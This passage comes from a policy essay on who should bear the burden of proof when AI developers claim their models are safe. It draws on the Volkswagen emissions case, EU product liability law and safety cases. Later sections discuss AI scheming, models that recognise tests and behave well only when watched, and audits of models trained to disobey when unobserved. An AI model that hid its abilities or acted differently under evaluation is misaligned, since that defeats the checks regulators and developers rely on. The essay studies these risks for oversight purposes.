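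A car can pollute more on the road without any cheating, because hills, cold weather and hard acceleration all affect emissions. Dan Carder, who ran the university's laboratory, said after later tests on other vehicles that a gap of three to four times would not surprise him (WVU Today, *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges*, 2017). The United States still had no on-road standard for cars then. Yet cheating was an old problem. The EPA had accused Volkswagen in 1973, and seven makers of heavy-duty engines in 1998, of using similar devices, according to a congressional research paper hosted by the Federation of American Scientists.

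Europe also had evidence of the gap before the scandal. ICCT (2014) examined 97 trips by 15 diesel cars, covering 6,400 kilometres, and found that nitrogen oxide emissions averaged about seven times the European limit. Many of the organisations that supplied the data belonged to a European working group that was already preparing an on-road test.

That test became compulsory for new models in September 2017 and for all new cars two years later. The car is driven on public roads with portable measuring equipment, so its software has no fixed pattern to recognise. Regulators at first allowed emissions of up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit, partly to give manufacturers time to adapt, and later lowered this to about 1.5 times. Since 2020, national authorities have also had to check a sample of vehicles already on the market, and the European Commission can test cars itself and fine manufacturers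 up to €30,000 per vehicle.

### Liability for defective products

When a product injures someone in the EU, the manufacturer can be liable even if it was not careless, but the injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) updates these rules and explicitly includes software. Under a correction published in May 2026, it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Older software falls under the old rules unless the manufacturer substantially modifies it.

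Suppose an AI app recommends insulin doses, and a user ends up in hospital after following its advice. Article 9 lets her ask the court to order disclosure once she has offered enough evidence to make her claim plausible. The dose shown in the app and a doctor's opinion that it was dangerous might be enough. The manufacturer must then hand over the relevant evidence it has, as far as necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets by limiting who sees them, and can make the manufacturer present technical material in a form she can understand.

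If the manufacturer does not hand over what Article 9 requires, the court must presume under Article 10 that the app was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the user shows that the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction caused the harm. According to the Directive's introductory text, failing to build in a legally required log counts as breaking such a rule (Council of the European Union, 2024). A manufacturer therefore cannot avoid this presumption by recording less than the law requires. By contrast, courts in much of Germany accept readings from speed cameras that store no raw data.

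Even when the manufacturer discloses everything, the user may be unable to prove her case because nobody can readily explain why the model recommended that dose. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, Article 10 requires her to show only that a defect is likely, or that the defect probably caused the harm, depending on which point she cannot prove. The court then presumes that point. The introductory text gives machine learning as an example of complex technology and states that a claimant need not explain how an AI system works to establish that proof is too difficult.

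The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions. It also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect even with the most advanced knowledge available, although countries may restrict this defence. Missing records put the defendant at a disadvantage under the English computer presumption, but under the Directive, a company found to have withheld records such as a fault log has to prove that its product was not defective.

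Someone still has to discover that the company withheld evidence. The Directive lets national law decide how specific a request must be, and its introductory text warns against "non-specific searches", so claimants could still struggle, as the sub-postmasters did, to know what to ask for.

Most sub-postmasters would have had no claim under these rules anyway. The Directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a wrongful demand for £3,000, and it does not apply to criminal trials. The victim of an attack with a dangerous virus could in principle sue the developer of a model that had helped to make the virus, and the attacker's role would not reduce the developer's liability. The victim would still have to show that the model was defective, with the help of the presumptions if they applied.

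Each EU country must also write the Directive into its own law. Germany's parliament did so in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The Austrian government had not put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Injured Austrians may have to rely on the old rules for a while, since a directive generally binds private companies only through national law.

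A second European proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue someone whose carelessness with an AI system caused harm. It could have helped, for example, a job applicant who suffered discrimination through an employer's screening program. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, courts could have ordered AI providers to produce evidence and, under certain conditions, presumed that the carelessness had caused the harm. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) reports that the Commission formally dropped the proposal in October 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. People with purely financial losses therefore still depend on each country's ordinary rules.

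### Which safeguards worked, and what they cost

| Field | Who runs the tests | Who must prove what | What others can check | Cost or delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medicines | The company, with doctors and laboratories | The company must prove safety and effectiveness before sale | Trial register, patient data, laboratories and hospitals | $30–150 million for a main trial; often over seven years to market |
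| US aircraft | The manufacturer, some of whose staff also act for the FAA | The manufacturer must show that the design meets the rules | Designs and test results, if the FAA knows to ask | A 20-month grounding after the MAX crashes |
| Cars | Mostly the manufacturer | The manufacturer must show that emissions are within limits | The car itself, in a laboratory or on the road | About $69,000 for the study that exposed Volkswagen |
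| EU product liability | The manufacturer | The injured person must prove a defect, unless the court presumes one | Evidence that a court orders the manufacturer to disclose | Legal costs, only where someone sues |

Boeing and Volkswagen both had to prove their products met the rules before selling them, and both still misled their regulators. Counting missing evidence against a company works only if the regulator can tell that evidence is missing. Drug trial registers help at little cost, because they let regulators see that a trial took place even if the company never reports the result. The FAA had no comparable list of Boeing's simulator tests.

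Different checks also catch different errors. Reanalysing patient data can reveal a miscalculation or an omission that favours the company, and visiting a hospital can reveal invented patients. Neither check would have exposed Volkswagen's cheating, because its laboratory figures were accurate. Exposing it required measuring emissions in conditions the software did not recognise as a test, and a regulator with the power to withhold approval until the company explained why the results differed from those in the laboratory.

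Most of the money and time in drug development goes into producing the evidence, because companies have to treat many patients and wait for the results. Checking that evidence is much cheaper. A seven-year testing programme would make little sense for AI models that developers replace within months, but registering a test in advance or keeping its raw data would add very little delay.

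## Who should have to prove what when a developer claims that a model is safe?

When a mistake could be catastrophic, the developer should have to persuade the regulator that the model is safe enough, since the developer holds most of the evidence. For less dangerous models, the regulator can reasonably accept the developer's results and check a sample. The burden should also depend on the type of claim, because a developer can support claims about what its model can do far better than promises about how it will behave.

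### How far the Horizon comparison goes

Like the Post Office, a frontier developer holds the system's code and logs and stands to lose money if someone finds a serious fault. If it keeps those records to itself, its claims can become almost impossible to rebut. *Transparency, Compliance, And Contestability When Code Is(n't) Law* (2022) points out that courts considered Horizon one case at a time, so no single defendant with limited resources could establish that it was unreliable. The paper recommends designing such systems on the assumption that the operator will resist transparency. Several AI developers have published findings that embarrassed them, but the same assumption is sensible for AI because rules are needed most when a company won't cooperate.

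The Post Office also had no duty to defend Horizon's reliability, as Economics Observatory's *Trust and technology* notes. An AI regulator can impose such a duty. In the EU, it can also demand the records without first knowing what they contain, which no sub-postmaster could do.

A criminal court gives the accused the benefit of the doubt because the state may punish them. For the same reason, the European Commission should have to prove a breach before it fines a developer. But delaying a model's release isn't a punishment, so "innocent until proven guilty" doesn't justify releasing a model that might be dangerous.

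MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13*, a set of lecture notes on the philosophy of law, contrasts criminal and civil cases. If a criminal court decides not to punish a defendant, it does not punish anyone else instead. In a civil claim over an injury, somebody has to bear the loss whatever the court decides. A regulator deciding whether to allow a model's release is closer to the civil court. It has no neutral choice when it is unsure, because the public bears the risk if it allows the release and loses any benefits of the model if it refuses.

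The biggest difference is that a court decides what happened, while a regulator has to predict what will happen. Complete records might have settled whether money was missing from Seema Misra's branch. But even with complete records of a virus test, a regulator cannot know whether one of a hundred million users will find a way to get dangerous help over the next year. So disclosure, which would probably have saved many sub-postmasters, is necessary but not sufficient for judging an AI model. *Burden of proof*, by the legal scholar Louis Kaplow, likewise treats the regulation of future conduct separately from ordinary enforcement.

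A regulator can also change its mind. It can let a few hundred vetted users try a model, watch what happens and then allow a wider release, whereas a jury cannot convict somebody provisionally. The regulator loses this flexibility if the developer publishes the model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies.

The Horizon case therefore supports making developers hand over their records and letting missing records count against them, but it doesn't show how safe a model has to be.

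### Accepting results unless someone objects

Accepting a developer's results unless somebody produces evidence against them takes the least effort. It also lets useful products reach people quickly, and the developer usually knows its model better than anyone else. If most models are harmless, a regulator that demanded full proof every time would spend most of its effort on harmless models.

Companies' safety policies can work in much the same way. A company typically promises stronger safeguards once its tests find a dangerous ability. *Taking control* (2023), a paper on extinction risks from AI, objects that such policies "reverse the burden of proof" because development continues until a test reveals a danger. In the virus example, the test found no danger, so such a policy would have required nothing more.

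The Law Commission addressed a similar worry about the computer presumption. In a passage that Bohm and colleagues quote, it said it expected courts to ensure that nobody was convicted merely for failing to produce evidence they could not have produced. The courts did not meet that expectation.

A regulator that chooses this option should therefore state in advance what evidence counts as a challenge, and should require little of it. One transcript in which the model gives real help with a virus should be enough to make the developer respond, as should a failed attempt by competent scientists to reproduce the developer's result. But outsiders may be unable to produce even this much evidence if they can use only the public version of the model, which refuses such requests.

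### Certificates

A regulator could instead require a named executive to certify that the company has tested the model properly. This costs almost nothing, and an executive who faces a penalty for a false statement has a reason to ask questions before signing.

Signing soon becomes routine, though, as it did at Fujitsu. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for documents that merely confirm what everyone already assumed. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) warn in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI companies could produce many such documents.

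Certificates are more useful for particular facts than for conclusions. An executive cannot know that a model is safe, but can find out whether the company tested the version it is releasing, how many batches it ran and whether it abandoned any tests. In the virus example, a form with a question about whether the testers had tried a version without safeguards would have exposed the mistake.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, suggest a more demanding requirement. The person who decides on a release would have to show that they can explain the safety argument, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. They would also have to list what they do not understand and say whether it matters. The researchers applied the idea to a fictional robot maker that wanted to use an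 AI coding agent, but they have not yet tried the tests on a real decision-maker. An executive could probably be coached to pass, but the tests would at least make it harder to approve a release without reading the safety argument.

### Safety cases

Under the most demanding option, the developer bears the legal burden and cannot release a model unless it persuades the regulator. It would normally do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and makers of aircraft, trains and self-driving cars now write them too. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), the starting assumption is the reverse of the computer presumption, because the system is assumed to be unsafe unless someone argues convincingly that it is safe.

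*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the regulator name the risks and set a maximum probability for each. In its illustrative list, the chance that AI-enabled biological weapons create a major global security risk must be below 1 in 100,000, and the limit for an unexpected economic shock is 1 in 1,000. The list gives no time period, which a real rule would need. Risk would also add up across models, so 100 models that each carried a separate 1 in 100,000 risk every year would together carry a risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year.

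*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four ways a developer can argue that a model is safe, and compares them to reasons to believe that a robber will not steal a diamond. The robber might be an infant (inability), be in jail (control) or be honest (trustworthiness), or the head of the security firm might vouch for the diamond's safety (deference). For AI, deference means relying on a trusted AI adviser's judgment that another system is safe.

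The developer in the virus example was making an inability argument. In full, it would need to establish that:

1. Its testers have listed the ways in which someone could use the model to make a virus.
2. They have designed safe substitute tasks that a model able to carry out those plans could also do.
3. The model fails those tasks even after further training on how to do them.
4. That training would have brought out the ability if the model had it.
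5. The model will not gain the ability after release.
6. The testers are about as good at finding dangerous uses as the people who might misuse the model.

The testers stopped when the model refused, so they had no evidence for the third and fourth steps. A reviewer who knew nothing about viruses could have noticed that this evidence was missing, which is a large part of the appeal of safety cases.

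Putting the burden of proof on developers also gives the work to the party that knows most. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) finds this reasoning behind several proposals, but shows mathematically that such schemes can work for some requirements and not for others. Buhl and colleagues compare safety cases with fixed rules, such as a list of compulsory tests. Fixed rules are easier to enforce consistently and usually cheaper to follow, but they go out of date, and the regulator has to know what good practice is. A safety case lets the developer choose its methods, but the regulator then has to judge each argument separately, which makes favouritism possible. Buhl and colleagues prefer safety cases for the most dangerous systems and fixed rules for better-understood risks.

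The usual objection to requiring developers to prove safety is that nobody can prove the absence of danger. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none (quoted in Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004, *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*). Even *Taking control*, which argues that developers should carry the burden of proof, concedes that AI experts "do not know how to show affirmative safety".

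Supporters can reply that the developer only has to show that the risk is low enough. This is right in principle but hard to apply to very small risks. Nobody can run a trial to see whether a model leads to a biological attack, so the developer would have to multiply a chain of estimates. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, expect expert judgement to keep an important role in such arguments even for conventional software.

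Google DeepMind has published a safety case that outsiders could examine. It argued that the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by secretly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The company reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness (a basic understanding of its own circumstances) to do this. Its tests were meant to show that the model lacked at least one of these.

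Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months reviewing the argument. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026), they concluded that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did badly on the company's own tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. They also doubted that causing severe harm takes exceptional stealth. In July 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone concealing anything.

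The reviewers' other example is weaker. A software error in 2012 cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million, less than half the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, $1 billion in losses. They set that threshold themselves because the safety case did not define the term. They were also unsure whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or meant it only as research, so it may not show how well a developer would argue if a release depended on it.

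One round of this review took one person about four months of full-time work. At that rate, a regulator with four full-time staff could review a dozen models a year, though developers would dislike waiting three months for an answer. Producing good evidence can take much more work than reviewing it. Bloomfield and Littlewood report that engineers spent 100 person-years on safety assurance for a Paris railway system with only about 20,000 lines of code.

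Under time pressure, developers increasingly use AI to write documents, and Barrett and colleagues warn that a fluent safety case may no longer show that any person understands the system. If one AI wrote the argument and another reviewed it, the regulator would be relying on AI advisers, much as in Clymer's deference argument, but nobody would have established that those advisers were trustworthy.

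Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method. Engineers build a safety case throughout a system's life, from design to retirement, but most AI proposals concentrate on tests just before release. They argue that an aircraft is safe because of careful decisions during its development, not merely because it did not crash in tests. A regulator who first sees the safety case just before release cannot ask the developer to leave dangerous biology out of the training data.

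Feakins and colleagues also object to a proposal by Clymer and colleagues that outside experts should put the system "on trial" by writing a "risk case", which argues that the model is dangerous. They say that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventor meant them to replace safety cases. This is a reason to be careful with the term "risk case", but a weak reason not to have someone argue against the developer. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case found problems by writing three counter-arguments. But an opponent needs access to the records as well as a right to speak, and Misra's expert did not have that access.

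### Shifting the burden when something happens

A regulator could accept a developer's results until a specified event occurs, then require proof. Two-stage disclosure would work like this in court. Under the version that Bohm and colleagues support, inadequate records would be enough to trigger the second stage. Other proposals sort systems in advance. PROBabLE Futures (2025) proposes that judges apply three levels of scrutiny, with the highest for complex probabilistic systems and the lowest for regulated devices that follow fixed rules.

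AI policy already has triggers based on computing and on a model's abilities. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the EU's computing threshold and a US order that set a threshold ten times higher. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each promise stronger controls when a model gains certain abilities.

A computing threshold is easy to check but only a rough guide to danger. An ability threshold is a better guide, but the developer usually runs the test that decides whether its model has reached that threshold. In the virus example, a bad test would have wrongly placed the model below the threshold.

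The best triggers are therefore ones the developer does not control, such as a serious incident or an outside evaluator getting the model to do something it supposedly could not do. Missing test logs should also count as a trigger, so that developers gain nothing by failing to keep them. With triggers, most useful products avoid the cost of a full safety case. This approach is much less suitable for catastrophic risks, because the catastrophe itself may be the first visible sign of trouble.

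### When a developer refuses access

A regulator can also draw an adverse inference, which means treating evidence a company withholds as if it were unfavourable. European courts will do something similar under the Product Liability Directive. This gives companies much less reason to withhold a bad result, even if the regulator never learns what it was.

*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) proposes a broad version of this. For any reported harm, a developer that keeps its practices closed would have to show that its model was not the cause. A developer that registers with a public authority how it trains and runs its models would instead be judged against a recognised standard. Rewarding openness this way makes sense, but some reports of harm are mistaken or invented. If a stranger says that a chatbot helped a burglar who cannot be identified, the developer may be no more able to disprove it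 than a sub-postmaster was to disprove a shortfall.

Companies also have honest reasons to refuse, including security, so the regulator should first offer a secure way to inspect the records. If the developer still refuses, the regulator should draw conclusions only about what the records would have settled. For example, if the developer withholds the logs of its test of whether the model can make viruses, the regulator can reasonably treat the test as if nobody had run it, but should not conclude that the model can make viruses.

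### A release decision in numbers

How much proof to require depends on what each kind of mistake costs. The figures in this example are invented.

Suppose that releasing a dangerous model does 99 times as much harm as holding back a safe one. Let p be the chance that a particular model is dangerous, and count the harm of holding back a safe model as 1. Releasing the model has an expected cost of 99 × p, and holding it back has an expected cost of 1 × (1 − p). Release is the better choice when:

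99p < 1 − p

p < 1/(1 + 99) = 1%

The legal scholar John Kaplan applied the same reasoning to criminal trials in 1968. Under his formula, which MIT OpenCourseWare sets out, a jury should convict if the probability of guilt is above 1/(1 + Dg/Di), where Dg is the harm of acquitting a guilty person and Di is the harm of convicting an innocent one. If convicting an innocent person is ten times worse, the jury needs to be about 91% sure before it convicts. For the regulator, failing to act is the worse mistake, so the same formula supports holding a model back even if the chance of danger is only a little over 1%.

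Now suppose that 10% of models of this kind are dangerous. The developer runs a test that 95% of safe models and 50% of dangerous ones pass. An independent evaluator then runs a better test, which 95% of safe models and 10% of dangerous ones pass. Out of 1,000 models:

| Stage | Safe models left | Dangerous models left | Chance that a remaining model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 900 | 100 | 100 ÷ 1,000 = 10% |
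| After the developer's test | 855 | 50 | 50 ÷ 905 = 5.5% |
| After both tests | 812 | 5 | 5 ÷ 817 = 0.6% |

The developer's test nearly halves the danger, to 5.5%, but that is still far above the 1% limit. If a model also passes the independent test, the regulator should allow its release. Together, the two tests wrongly hold back about 88 of the 900 safe models, but without the independent test the regulator should allow none of them to be released, so developers of safe models benefit from it too.

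If the developer refused to show its logs and the regulator disregarded the developer's test, 10 of the 865 models that passed the independent test would be dangerous, or about 1.2%. The regulator should then refuse approval. This mild adverse inference can change the decision without requiring the regulator to assume that the model is dangerous.

The 0.6% figure assumes that the two tests' mistakes are unrelated. Suppose they share a flaw, for example because some dangerous models can tell when they are being tested and behave well in both tests. The independent test might still pass only 10 of the original 100 dangerous models, but all 10 could be among the 50 that passed the developer's test. A model that passed both tests would then have a 10 ÷ 822, or 1.2%, chance of being dangerous, and the regulator should not allow its release.

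The chance of danger could be higher, because the evaluator may have measured the 10% pass rate on models that could not recognise a test. If all 50 dangerous models also passed the independent test, the chance would be 50 ÷ 862, or 5.8%, because that test would have removed 43 safe models and no dangerous ones. The regulator could allow the release only if no more than 8 of those 50 passed the independent test.

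Developers could easily make this mistake in a safety case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes two ways of combining confidence in separate claims, and both assume that the claims are independent. In *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) modelled an argument that combined testing with a different type of evidence. In one plausible example, adding the second type cut the remaining doubt to a third. In others, adding entirely favourable evidence lowered overall confidence, though Littlewood and Wright could not say whether this happens when real experts judge real systems.

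Running the same test more often does not solve the problem either. Bloomfield and Littlewood describe a safety system that responds correctly 4,603 times in a row. If the tests resemble real use, this gives 99% confidence that the system fails less than once in 1,000 times, which leaves 1% doubt. Suppose an engineer is only 99% sure that the tests resemble real use, and cautiously assumes that the claim is false if they do not. The doubt is then 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.01, or about 2%. A million more tests of the same kind could not bring it below 1%. The engineer would need a different kind of evidence, and so would a regulator who suspected that a model could recognise its tests.

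Every input can also be disputed. If 20% of such models were dangerous instead of 10%, the two tests would leave a 1.4% chance of danger and the regulator should refuse. Nobody knows the pass rates of real safety tests with much precision, because there is no large collection of models that everyone agrees are dangerous. Researchers can train models to misbehave and count how many a test catches, but those models may be easier or harder to catch than ones that became dangerous by accident.

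The number 99 is a judgement about values as much as facts, and it should vary with the product. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) asked whether drug trials should accept the usual 2.5% chance of wrongly favouring a useless drug. They put the best figure for pancreatic cancer between 23.9% and 27.8%, because the disease is so deadly and doctors can do so little about it. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, so the usual rule was too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lenient for prostate cancer. A single standard of proof for all AI models would probably also be too strict for some and too lenient for others.

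### Different burdens for different claims

For models that seem well below any dangerous threshold, it would probably be enough to require developers to certify specific facts, keep test logs and undergo random checks. For more capable models, the developer should carry the legal burden of proof, and the evidence it must produce should depend on what it claims.

| Claim | What the developer would have to show | What would reopen the question | What rests on judgement |
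|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: the model cannot do it | Failure without safeguards and after further training, with all attempts reported, plus an independent test of a different design | One reproducible success by anyone | Whether the test tasks resemble the real danger, and how large a safety margin to leave |
| Safeguards: the model could do it, but protections stop it | Independent attackers failed after a stated amount of effort, the weights are secure and monitoring works | A new way round the protections, or a failed check after release | How hard real attackers will try, and how much harm one success would do |
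| Behaviour: the model could do it but will not | Consistent conduct in tests and real use, supported by training records and evidence from inside the model | Serious misconduct anywhere, including in a test | Whether good conduct in known situations will continue in new ones |

A strict burden of proof best suits claims that a model cannot do something. A challenger should need to produce only one success to refute such a claim, because one success proves that the model has the ability, and even a hundred failures only make it less likely. The developer can leave a margin, as Clymer and colleagues recommend, by showing that the model also fails much easier versions of the task. But fewer developers will be able to make these claims as models improve. Anthropic, for example, could not have told a regulator that Mythos Preview was unable to attack a company network.

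When a model does have a dangerous ability, the developer has to rely on safeguards, and proving at release that they work is not enough, because users try new ways around them every day. Buhl and colleagues suggest that if a safety case assumes the model refuses a certain share of harmful requests, the developer should measure the actual share after release. Regulators could make this a condition of release, starting with a small group of users and widening access if the model refuses as many harmful requests as the safety case assumed. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also predicts that requiring developers to prove safety would encourage phased releases. A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot base its safety case on safeguards, because users can remove them.

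A fixed time limit on the regulator's review protects developers from endless delay, but if silence counts as approval when the limit expires, an understaffed regulator will in practice presume that models are safe. It would be better to let the regulator extend the deadline once, with written reasons, for models that could do catastrophic harm.

Claims about behaviour are the hardest to prove, because a model that behaves well by choice can give the same answers as one that behaves well because it suspects a test. Wasil and colleagues propose checking whether a developer can tell the two apart. Someone would prepare, say, 100 models that give the same outputs in a set of situations, including some trained to disobey when they think nobody is paying attention. The developer would have to identify the deceptive ones from their internal workings alone. Because the investigators failed in the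 British institute's auditing game, few developers seem likely to pass soon. Until developers can pass, a regulator should not accept good behaviour as the only protection against a catastrophe. The developer would have to limit who can use the model or what it can reach, and defend those limits as safeguards.
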